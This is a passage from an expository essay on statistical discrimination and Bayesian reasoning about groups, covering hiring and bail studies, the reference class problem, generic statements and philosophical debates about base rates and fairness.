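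Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets out both models. In Phelps's model, an employer weights a test score by its reliability, as in the earlier ability-test example. Applicants with the same score therefore get different estimates if their groups' averages differ, or if the averages are equal but the test is less reliable for one group. If both groups average 100, the employer estimates the ability of someone who scores 120 at 116 when the reliability is 0.8, and at 110 when it is 0.5. An employer who hires only people with an estimate above 112 would accept the applicant in the first case and reject them in the second.

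In Arrow's account, employers' belief about a group can become true because they act on it. Suppose that training raises a worker's chance of getting a job worth an extra $10,000 by 50 percentage points in one group but only 10 in another, because employers expect the second group's members to be untrained and discount their good test results. Training is then worth $5,000 to members of the first group and $1,000 to members of the second, so fewer people in the second group train. The employers' belief is correct, although the groups started out with the same abilities and everyone would be better off if employers expected both groups to train.

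### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, add a third possibility, that employers act on false beliefs about groups. They show that dislike, correct beliefs and false beliefs can all lead to the same decisions.

Four invented employers use a test with a reliability of 0.8, and ability in group B averages 110, as all four know. Each hires members of B whose estimated ability is at least 120, which requires a score of 122.5. All four require a score of 125 from members of group A, each for a different reason described below.

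| Employer | True average of A | Believed average of A | Estimated ability required of A | Score required of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a correct belief | 100 | 100 | 120 | 125 |
| Has a false belief | 110 | 100 | 120 | 125 |
| Dislikes A | 110 | 110 | 122 | 125 |
| Exaggerates the difference but favours A | 100 | 90 | 118 | 125 |

A researcher who sees only the hiring decisions can't tell these employers apart. Knowing the groups' true average ability rules out some explanations but still leaves more than one. If A's true average is 110, the employer may have a false belief or may dislike A. If it is 100, the employer may have accurate beliefs, or may have an exaggerated stereotype offset by a preference for A.

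Researchers have usually assumed that beliefs are correct, which would lead them to conclude that the employer with the false belief dislikes A. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination that ten leading economics journals published between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination and 49 tried to determine whether dislike or beliefs caused it, but only seven tested whether false beliefs could be responsible. Seven measured beliefs, and three of those did not check whether the beliefs were accurate. Although the final version of the review was published in 2025, it can't show whether practice has improved since 2018.

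Researchers can separate dislike from belief by giving employers more evidence of the same kind. If every applicant takes the test twice, the employer with the false belief needs an average score of 122.5 from A and 121.25 from B, so the gap falls from 2.5 points to 1.25. For the employer who dislikes A, the gap falls only to 2.25, because more evidence reduces the effect of beliefs about the group but doesn't change the dislike. This method can't show whether the beliefs were correct. To find that out, a researcher has to ask people what they believe and compare their answers with the facts.

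### Employers who learned the true averages

Bohren and colleagues did this in an online experiment. They gave 50 mathematics questions to 589 people in the United States and India, who served as the workers. Another 577 people then acted as employers, and each made wage offers for 20 of these workers. The employers saw each worker's sex, age and country, along with details such as a favourite sport, but not the worker's score. They earned a cent for every question a hired worker had answered correctly, minus a wage, and the rules rewarded them for offering what they thought the worker was worth. Offers in cents can therefore be compared with scores.

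| | Gap in wage offers | Gap in true scores | Gap in believed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Americans minus Indians | −2.14 | 0.65 | −2.72 |
| Younger minus older workers | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

The employers offered Indians more than Americans, although Americans scored slightly higher. They believed that Indians had scored 2.72 points higher, which is more than enough to explain the offers. A researcher who assumed that the employers' beliefs were correct would instead conclude that they disliked Americans. The employers may have been right about some wider population but not realised that people who take paid online surveys differ from it.

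Employers underestimated the difference between men and women, overestimated the difference between younger and older workers, and got the direction of the difference between the countries wrong. The true differences for age and country were too small to be statistically significant, so employers believed there were clear gaps where there may have been none.

The employers' beliefs were also incoherent. They had read that the average score was 36.95, yet they estimated averages of 34.04 for men and 32.14 for women. The two groups can't both be below the overall average. Bohren and colleagues suggest that caution lowered the estimates, since employers could lose money by expecting too much. Half of the employers had a large financial incentive to state their beliefs accurately, but they gave nearly the same answers as the other half.

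Employers' average beliefs about a group explain their average wage offers fairly well, but the link is much weaker for individual employers. The correlation between an employer's stated belief about a group and the wages that employer offered its members was only 0.10 to 0.15. Many employers may have formed the belief only when asked.

Bohren and colleagues then told the employers each group's true average and asked for ten more offers. Indians' advantage over Americans fell from 2.14 cents to 1.07, though a full correction would have removed it. But women's disadvantage grew from 1.05 cents to 1.69, because employers had underestimated how much better the men had done. Correcting a false belief makes decisions more accurate, but it reduces discrimination only if the belief had exaggerated the difference.

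The researchers did not measure beliefs again after giving employers the information, so some employers may have changed their offers because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Accurate figures also don't guarantee accurate judgements, as the experiments on top performers described earlier showed.

### Criminal records on application forms

Many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms but let them check later. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men, who are more likely than others to have a record. But an employer who can't see whether an applicant has a conviction may guess from the applicant's race.

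Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the effects of ban-the-box laws, which bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect in 2015. The applicants were men of about 21 or 22 seeking entry-level jobs, mostly in shops and restaurants. They came in pairs, one with a name common among White men and the other with one common among Black men. The researchers randomly gave some applicants a conviction for a property or drug crime.

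The table shows how often employers that stopped asking about convictions responded positively. The figures are from the summary in Autor's (2025) lecture slides, *Crime, policy, and prejudice*.

| Applicant | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Black, with a conviction | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| White, with a conviction | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| Black, no conviction | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White, no conviction | 14.1% | 14.8% |

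When employers could see whether applicants had a criminal record, the record strongly affected callbacks and race had little effect. White applicants got 7% more callbacks than Black applicants, a gap of 0.8 percentage points that was not statistically significant. After these employers stopped asking about convictions, White applicants got 43% more callbacks, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. Black men without a conviction lost the most, because they could no longer show that they had none. At employers who had never asked about convictions, the gap hardly changed over the same period.

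The direction of this change is what Bayes' rule requires, but its size is harder to reconcile with the rule. If race is related to convictions, it should affect the estimate more when the employer doesn't know whether an applicant has one. After the law, Black applicants' callback rate was 10.3%, about 57% of the way from the rate for men without a conviction (13.4%) to the rate for men with one (8.0%). Employers thus behaved as though about 57% of the Black applicants had a conviction. NELP's *Ban-the-Box “Statistical Discrimination” Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions*, from an organisation that supports the laws, quotes the corresponding figures from a 2017 version of Agan and Starr's paper: employers acted as though more than half of young Black applicants had a felony conviction, whereas in survey data 18.5% of Black men and 15.7% of White men had a conviction by the age of 22, and the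 difference almost disappeared among men with similar education.

If employers had used those percentages in the same way, Black applicants would have received callbacks about 12.4% of the time and White applicants about 13.3%, a gap of 0.9 percentage points, barely more than before the law.

This calculation assumes that callbacks fall steadily as the chance of a conviction rises, but they might not. An employer who interviewed only applicants with less than a 17% chance of a conviction would interview every White applicant (15.7%) and no Black applicants (18.5%), without holding any false beliefs. In the model that Autor teaches, employers likewise either consider a group or exclude it.

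Agan and Starr have a good reply to this objection. They had also randomly given half of the applicants a high school diploma and the other half a GED, a certificate for people who left school without a diploma. A GED predicts a conviction much more strongly than race does. Employers with accurate beliefs and a strict limit should therefore have started to avoid applicants with a GED when the question disappeared, but the employers in the study did not. They must have given too much weight to race, too little to the certificate, or both.

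General dislike of Black applicants is also a poor explanation, because it should have produced a clear gap while employers could still see the records. But the experiment did not measure employers' beliefs, and hostility may have helped to create the false belief.

### Defendants at the margin of release

American bail judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial, and on what terms. Their legal task is fairly narrow. They must release most people while limiting the risk that those released will commit crimes or otherwise misbehave before trial. Records show which released defendants were arrested again, so researchers can compare the decisions with their results.

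Comparing the rearrest rates of all the White and all the Black defendants whom judges released can be a badly misleading test of bias. For example, an unbiased judge might release everyone whose risk of rearrest is 40% or less. If 80 of every 100 White defendants released have a risk of 10% and 20 have a risk of 40%, their average risk is 16%. If the split among Black defendants released is 50 and 50, their average risk is 25%. Someone comparing these averages could conclude that the judge was too lenient towards Black defendants, although the judge applied the same limit to everyone.

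In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) instead compared marginal defendants, those whom a slightly stricter judge would have detained. In the example, marginal defendants of both races have a 40% risk of rearrest. If the judge detained Black defendants at a lower risk than White defendants, the marginal Black defendant would be less likely to be rearrested than the marginal White one.

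In Miami and Philadelphia, chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, so researchers can estimate the rearrest rate of marginal defendants by comparing strict and lenient judges, even though nobody can identify those defendants individually. Suppose a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and a lenient judge releases 700 of 1,000 similar ones. If the lenient judge's defendants have 30 more rearrests, the extra 100 people released have a rearrest rate of 30%.

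In the 2017 working paper, Arnold and colleagues estimated that release raised the rearrest rate of marginal White defendants by 24.6 percentage points and that of marginal Black defendants by 4.9 points, with the latter estimate not distinguishable from zero. The difference was 19.8 points, so judges were detaining Black defendants who were much safer than some of the White defendants they released. Accurate statistical discrimination can't explain this, because a judge with correct beliefs and the same risk limit for both groups would have equalised the two rates.

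The subtraction identifies the marginal defendants exactly only if the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. If the two judges rank defendants differently, the 30 extra rearrests come from a mixture of people. The method must also give similar weight to the same kinds of judges for both races. Arnold and colleagues calculated that one source of error, the limited number of judges, could account for at most 1.1 points. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, but if the police arrest Black people more readily, the marginal Black defendants were even safer than they appear.

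The test detects both dislike and false stereotypes but cannot distinguish them, so Arnold and colleagues looked for other evidence. Black and White judges showed similar bias, which would be surprising if it came from dislike, but the estimates for each were too imprecise to be strong evidence. Stronger evidence is that Black defendants were over-represented among those with the highest predicted risk, especially of violent crime. Under the representativeness model, this would lead judges to exaggerate the whole group's risk, even if the average difference between groups were very small. Hispanic defendants were not significantly over-represented among the highest-risk defendants, and judges showed no bias against them. The published abstract calls the evidence for stereotypes "suggestive", which seems right because the comparison covers only a few groups.

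A judge can pass the marginal test and still treat equally safe people differently. If neither of two defendants would commit a crime if released, but the judge correctly believes that one belongs to a riskier group, that defendant is more likely to stay in jail. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the random assignment of judges in New York City to measure discrimination, including this kind. They attribute about two thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants to discrimination, and found evidence of both bias and statistical discrimination. In the first version of the paper, they trace the statistical part to a higher average risk among Black defendants and to less precise information about them, the same two differences as in Phelps's model.

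### Whether experience corrects beliefs

A record of a decision doesn't include the decision-maker's estimate of the probability. A judge who detains someone may have thought the risk was 30% or 60%. A shop manager who ignores an application may be following a company rule rather than their own judgement. Bail decisions are closer to intuitive judgements, because judges make them on the spot with little information. But even bail records can't show whether a judge with a false belief about a group reasoned badly or drew sensible conclusions from unrepresentative cases.

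Experience seems to help. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found substantially more racial bias among inexperienced and part-time judges, and in the working paper they report signs that experienced judges predict misconduct better for defendants of every race. Practice may have improved their judgement, although the same pattern would appear if judges who predicted badly tended to leave. Experience doesn't remove all error. In work that Arnold and colleagues cite, Jon Kleinberg and others calculated that using a computer program that predicts defendants' risk without using race could reduce crime, the number of people in jail and racial disparities at the same time.

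Judges and employers get feedback only about the people they release or hire, which limits what they can learn. A judge who detains safe defendants never learns that they were safe, much as newcomers who avoid a group after one bad meeting don't learn that it is friendly.

Whether feedback corrects an early mistake also depends on the job. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) in which a firm can employ one of two workers and believes the first is very slightly more likely to be good. In research, the news about a worker is mostly good, such as a new publication. If the first worker has no early success, the firm soon thinks no better of that worker than of the second, and from then on it treats the two alike. For a night guard or an airline pilot, the news is mostly bad, such as a burglary or an emergency landing. Every quiet week raises the firm's opinion of the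 first worker, so the second gets a chance only if the first fails. A tiny difference in initial beliefs can therefore determine a whole career in the second kind of job but hardly matters in the first, even though the firm follows Bayes' rule in both.

More information can make beliefs worse if a person holds one false belief that no evidence can shift. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2019) models people who update correctly about everything except their own ability, which they overrate. Suppose a man deserves 50 points of success and gets 50, but is certain that he deserves 60. If he has no other evidence, he concludes that discrimination against his group lowers his success by 10 points. He therefore thinks that a member of his own group who gets 50 deserves 60, and that a member of a competing group who gets 50 deserves only 40. If he also sees some evidence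 that discrimination is rare, he can put part of the shortfall down to bad luck. The more precisely success reflects ability, the less he can blame luck and the more he blames discrimination. Heidhues and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether overconfident people are more prejudiced in this way.

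## Philosophical arguments about what agreement with Bayes' rule would justify

A judgement that agrees with Bayes' rule follows correctly from what a person believed beforehand and the evidence they considered. It may still be false or unreasonable, because the rule doesn't determine the earlier beliefs or which of the many facts about a stranger a person should consider. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong when correct reasoning leads to a bad belief, and about whether people can have good reasons not to use a base rate.

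### A person who belongs to two groups

A trait may be common in one of a person's groups and rare in another. The difficulty of choosing which group's frequency to use is called the reference class problem. Philosophers usually treat it as a problem for people who define probabilities as frequencies, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations of probability face versions of it.

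Suppose 80 of a town's 100 farmers vote Conservative, and 20 of its 100 vegetarians do. Maria is one of a handful of vegetarian farmers there. Her chance of voting Conservative is 80% based on her job alone, but 20% based on her diet alone. The estimate should use the share of vegetarian farmers who vote Conservative, which could be anything from none to all of them given these counts.

An observer could combine the two figures by assuming that, among people who vote the same way, farming and vegetarianism are unrelated. Bayes' rule then gives:

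odds for Maria = odds for farmers × odds for vegetarians / odds for all voters

The odds are 4 for farmers and 1/4 for vegetarians, so the answer depends on the town as a whole:

| Conservative share of all voters | Odds for all voters | Estimate for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/4 | 80% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |

In the first row, vegetarians vote like everyone else, so Maria's diet doesn't change the estimate from the farmers' figure. In the last row, farmers vote like everyone else, so her job doesn't change it from the vegetarians' figure. But the assumption behind the table could easily be false. Vegetarian farmers might all be organic growers whose politics resemble neither group's. A Bayesian with a prior for every combination of job and diet will always have an answer, but here it would come from the prior, because nobody has counted the vegetarian farmers' votes.

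The usual advice is to use the narrowest group for which there are data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a case where that isn't enough. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. The advice excludes the figure for the crowd, since both smaller groups lie within it, but doesn't settle which of the other two figures to use, since neither group contains the other.

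These numbers are enough to determine whether Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred must therefore have paid. If eleven people had paid, the counts would not have been enough to tell.

The problem also complicates the common demand that we judge people as individuals, because any estimate from data has to group a person with others. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, calls the demand "disarmingly slippery" and considers several things it could mean. One sensible version is that people should use more of what they know about the person they are judging.

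In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin was giving a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, and nearly all of its attendants were Black. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, remarks that the woman's error did not seem to be neglect of the base rate. Roth and Tolbert reply that she used the wrong reference class, because the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't. Suppose there were 30 Black attendants for every Black member, and one attendant in 100 was out of uniform. The odds that a Black man in a suit was an attendant would be 30 × 1/100, or 0.3, a probability of 23%. She could have had the base rate right and still have reached an improbable conclusion by ignoring his clothes.

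Organisations that make many predictions can use their records to reconcile models that disagree. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will need to return, and they often give different risks. In Roth and Tolbert's method, the hospital separates the patients for whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk from those for whom the second does, and takes the larger group. If the models' average predictions for that group are 30% and 20%, and 22% of the patients actually returned, the first model is eight points too high, so the hospital lowers that model's predictions for the group. Each correction reduces a model's squared error, so the process eventually stops, leaving two models that rarely disagree by much. In their example, where the models start out fairly accurate, about 34,000 records are enough to bring the predictions within five points of each other for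 95% of patients. Someone judging a stranger has no such records, and even for the hospital, agreement between models doesn't establish the true risk of any one patient.

### Where the fault lies

People can reason correctly from a biased sample, as newcomers do when they avoid a group after one bad meeting. News reports can also be a biased sample. Suppose that group A makes up 20% of a city and commits 20% of its burglaries, but local journalists are twice as likely to report a burglary if a member of A committed it. A third of the reported burglaries will then be by members of A, and a viewer who takes the reports as a fair sample will conclude that members of A are twice as likely as other people to be burglars. The viewer is at fault if they had reason to suspect the journalists' choices and failed to take it into account; otherwise, the fault is in the evidence.

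An unjustified prior is harder to assess. A person might have a prior equivalent to having met 90 hostile members of a group and 10 friendly ones. After meeting 20 members, all friendly, they should still think that 90 in 120, or 75%, are hostile. Someone whose prior was equivalent to having met one member of each kind would put the figure at about 5%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly. A subjective Bayesian finds no fault in either, while an objective Bayesian would want to know what supports the 100 imaginary meetings. The first person is at fault if their prior merely expresses dislike, but if they relied on parents they had good reason to trust, the fault lies mainly in what the parents told them. The calculation can't distinguish these cases because it uses the same numbers in both.

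An accurate belief can still be flawed. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability, which is how far a person can properly extend it to unobserved cases. On this account, anyone who believes a statistic also has an implicit idea of the circumstances in which it would hold, and that idea can be wrong even when the statistic is right.

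For example, suppose that 15% of the engineers in a country are women, and that Sam believes this. He also assumes, without having thought about it, that the figure reflects what women are like. When asked about a country that trains and recruits engineers differently, he says 15% again, although the true share there is 40%. A survey that compared his belief about his own country with official records would find no error, because it wouldn't measure the part of his belief that is at fault. Munton holds that the same flaw affects beliefs with no moral significance, such as a birdwatcher's assumption that the mix of species in one garden is the same everywhere.

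In a talk titled *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge*, Munton argued that some hesitancy about base rates makes sense, and considered how children's books represent minority groups. A picture book in which half the engineers are women misstates the current share of women among engineers in Sam's country, but it may give children a more accurate idea of who could become an engineer.

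### What "Canadians are nice" means

Researchers usually measure stereotypes as percentages, but people rarely express them that way. They use generic sentences like "Canadians are nice", which generalise about a group without words such as "all" or "most". People accept such sentences both when nearly all members of the group have the trait, as in "tigers are striped", and when very few do, as in "mosquitoes carry malaria".

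The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explains this by denying that generics are claims about frequency. As Ralston summarises her theory, generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which is why people's judgements of them don't follow how common a property is. Leslie argues that people accept a generic about a rare property if the property is striking, especially if it is dangerous.

In *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, Stegenga (2024) defends an account based on probabilities. He argues that the same kind of sentence can make any of five claims, and that listeners use context to work out which one the speaker intends. The last column applies each claim to the earlier example, in which 5% of group A and 4% of everyone else have a trait.

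| Form | What it claims | Example | "As have the trait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All members have the property | Dogs are mammals | False |
| Absolute | More than some share, at least half, have it | Dogs have four legs | False |
| Relative | It is more common than in a comparison group | Dogs give birth to live young | True, if 1.25 times is enough |
| Unique capacity | Only members have it | Dogs have canine transmissible cancer | False |
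| Capacity | At least one member has it | Dogs are violent | True |

The relative form uses the same ratio as the representativeness model, so a trait that comes to mind because it is distinctive will often make a relative generic true. Stegenga adds a second condition, naturalness, which requires that something fairly stable about the group explain why its members have the property. Most books are paperbacks, but "books are paperbacks" sounds false because nothing about books requires them to be paperbacks. Many Russians have voted for a man called Vladimir, but few people would call that a trait of Russians.

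The accounts differ over the sentence "Muslims are terrorists". Terrorism is striking and dangerous, so Leslie's original theory risked implying that the sentence is true. Leslie later suggested that such sentences also imply that something in the group's nature produces the property, which would make this one false. Stegenga thinks there is a simpler explanation. He reads "mosquitoes carry malaria" as meaning that only mosquitoes carry it, and the corresponding claim that only Muslims are terrorists is plainly false. But his reading of the mosquito sentence has to be restricted to insects, because infected people also carry the parasite.

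If Leslie is right, comparing people's beliefs with census figures tests their statistical beliefs but may not test their stereotypes. Bian and Cimpian point out that many more people would agree that Asians are really good at maths than that Asians are right-handed, even though they know that right-handedness is more common. Stegenga thinks a stereotype can be accurate or inaccurate, but that we can't tell which without knowing the form the speaker had in mind. If 60% of Canadians and 50% of other people were nice, "Canadians are nice" would be true if it meant that a bare majority of Canadians are nice, and false if it meant that 80% are. Stegenga also thinks that surveys like those Jussim reviews are not enough to assess a stereotype, because it can match the statistics and still fail the naturalness condition.

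That criticism seems too strong for the surveys themselves. Someone who estimates that 30% of a group finish college makes no claim about why, so the estimate can be correct. Stegenga also concedes that naturalness has no well-defined measure. His condition matters most when people use a statistic to predict what would happen in other circumstances, and Munton also locates the flaw in such predictions.

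Generic sentences can also spread false beliefs among people who reason well. Stegenga cites a 2010 experiment about invented animals called lorches. Participants who read "lorches have purple feathers" took it to mean that most lorches do, but participants who learned that only a small proportion have purple feathers still accepted the sentence as true. Someone who has seen a few purple lorches could therefore sincerely tell a friend that lorches have purple feathers, and the friend would reasonably conclude that most do. In another experiment, people who read "Zarpies hate ice cream" were more likely to see a trait as part of Zarpies' nature than people who read the same thing about one Zarpie.

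### Priors chosen to fit the answers

If a researcher can choose the prior after seeing someone's answer, almost any answer can look rational. Suppose a man says that a member of group A has an 80% chance of having the trait, when the true figure is 5%. Membership of A multiplies the odds by only 1.23, so the researcher could assume his prior was about 76% and report that he had followed Bayes' rule exactly.

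The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a general complaint of this kind in 2012. According to Hahn's summary in *The Bayesian boom* (2014), they argued that modellers have so much freedom in choosing priors, likelihoods and goals that their theories are often unfalsifiable "just so" stories.

In *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*, Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) illustrate the problem with a famous puzzle. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 2 and 7. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Only the E and the 7 could refute the rule, but most people choose the E and the 2. Bayesian psychologists showed that choosing the E and the 2 is a good way to look for evidence if vowels and even numbers are rare, for example if 22% of cards have a vowel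 and 27% have an even number. The 7 would then probably have a consonant behind it whether or not the rule was true, while a vowel behind the 2 would be surprising unless the rule was true.

Crupi and Calzavarini object that the modellers assumed rarity largely because of people's choices. A theory gains less support from results it was adjusted to fit than from results it predicted. They also criticise researchers who prefer a Bayesian model on the grounds that it makes behaviour rational, since how people ought to think is no evidence of how they do think.

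Hahn replies that a flexible model can still be precise. John Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories has an adjustable constant for how readily they create new categories, but it makes definite predictions for each value. Rival models have predicted people's behaviour better, which couldn't have happened if Anderson's model were unfalsifiable. Its prior has the same mathematical form as the one Gershman and Cikara use to explain when people treat an unusual lawyer as an exception, so their theory can be tested in the same way. Hahn adds that some Bayesian models have no adjustable constants, because researchers take the priors from the participants or from the task.

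Bayesian accounts of judgements about groups differ in how easily data could contradict them. In the lawyer-engineer experiment, the Bayesian prediction did not depend on what participants thought of engineers, so no choice of likelihood ratio could have made it fit contrary results. Explanations that attribute illusory correlation to shrinkage are more flexible, because a researcher who can choose the prior can fit a bias in either direction.

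With the prior fixed at 50%, however, shrinkage correctly predicts the direction of the bias in both of Hamilton and Gifford's experiments but can't explain why many estimates fell on the wrong side of 50%. The fixed version is therefore testable and has partly failed. Experimenters could test the flexible versions more severely by measuring participants' expectations before showing them any examples. But even a model that passed would only explain the bias. Justifying the bias would require showing that participants had good reason for their prior.

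### Gendler's dilemma

Some people set base rates aside for ethical reasons, like the participants who would not say that the man was more likely to be the doctor. Gendler argues that this harms their knowledge or reasoning, and that the alternative does too. People in a racially unequal society can either ignore real differences between groups, which is base rate neglect, or learn the differences and acquire automatic associations that they reject and have to suppress. Gendler concludes that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable".

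She cites experiments by Philip Tetlock and his colleagues on insurance premiums as evidence of the first drawback. Most participants thought it legitimate to charge more in riskier neighbourhoods, but rejected the practice when they learned that the risk was correlated with race. She supports the second with studies by Jennifer Richeson in which White students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a Black experimenter than after talking to a White one. The drop was larger among students who more readily associated Black people with negative words. The second half of the dilemma is only as strong as laboratory findings of this sort.

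Associations can also differ from base rates, as Gendler's own essay illustrates. She withholds Franklin's race at first, expecting readers to guess it from the title of his book, *From Slavery to Freedom*. But she notes that none of the seven authors on one list of the best histories of slavery was of African descent. Readers who relied on the title were probably using representativeness, and they could give up that kind of association without losing any statistical knowledge.

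Several replies accept that people should know the facts but deny that the facts must always come to mind. Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, argues that people can keep their knowledge of stereotypes, which they need in order to recognise unfair treatment, while making it less likely to intrude where it is irrelevant. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* similarly argues that people can arrange their surroundings so that harmful associations stay inactive. Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, goes further and argues that avoiding automatic stereotyping is often better for accuracy as well as fairness, even when the stereotype reflects a real difference, because an observer who thinks of the stereotype may misread or overlook facts about the person. These replies are convincing when good evidence about the individual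 is available, as it was at the Cosmos Club, but less so when an observer knows only the person's group.

Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, address that harder case. In their example, you read a sound study of 500 women who work at universities, 30% of whom are faculty and 70% administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start a job at your local university. Gendler's argument implies that you should estimate a 30% chance that she is on the faculty. Babic and Johnson King deny that rationality requires this, because the estimate also depends on your prior, and you may choose a prior that reflects how bad different mistakes would be. If you think mistaking a professor for an assistant is worse than the reverse, you can start with a higher probability that she is on the faculty.

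Their argument is formally correct, but the prior has to be strong. To give Mary an even chance after reading the study, you would need a prior equivalent to having met, say, 600 women on the faculty and 400 assistants:

(600 + 150) / (1,000 + 500) = 50%

If the study had covered 50,000 women, the same prior would give 31%. The reply therefore offers little help with base rates that large surveys have measured well. A hostile person could also claim the same freedom to choose a prior, and choose one that makes Mary less likely to be on the faculty. Babic and Johnson King can answer that their prior reflects a morally better view of how bad each kind of error is, but then the reason for preferring their prior is ethical.

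Other philosophers hold that a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher, a view known as moral encroachment. On this view, a 90% probability might justify believing that a man in a shop is a customer but not that a Black man at a club is a member of staff, because wrongly taking him for staff would demean him. Supporters can point out that people already ask for more evidence when an error would do serious harm, as courts do before convicting someone. Critics reply that the potential harm is a reason to act cautiously, for example by politely asking the man who he is, but doesn't affect whether the belief is likely to be true. Moral encroachment concerns when a person may go from thinking something probable to simply believing it, and Bayes' rule contains no threshold for that step. The view therefore doesn't require anyone to change the 90%.
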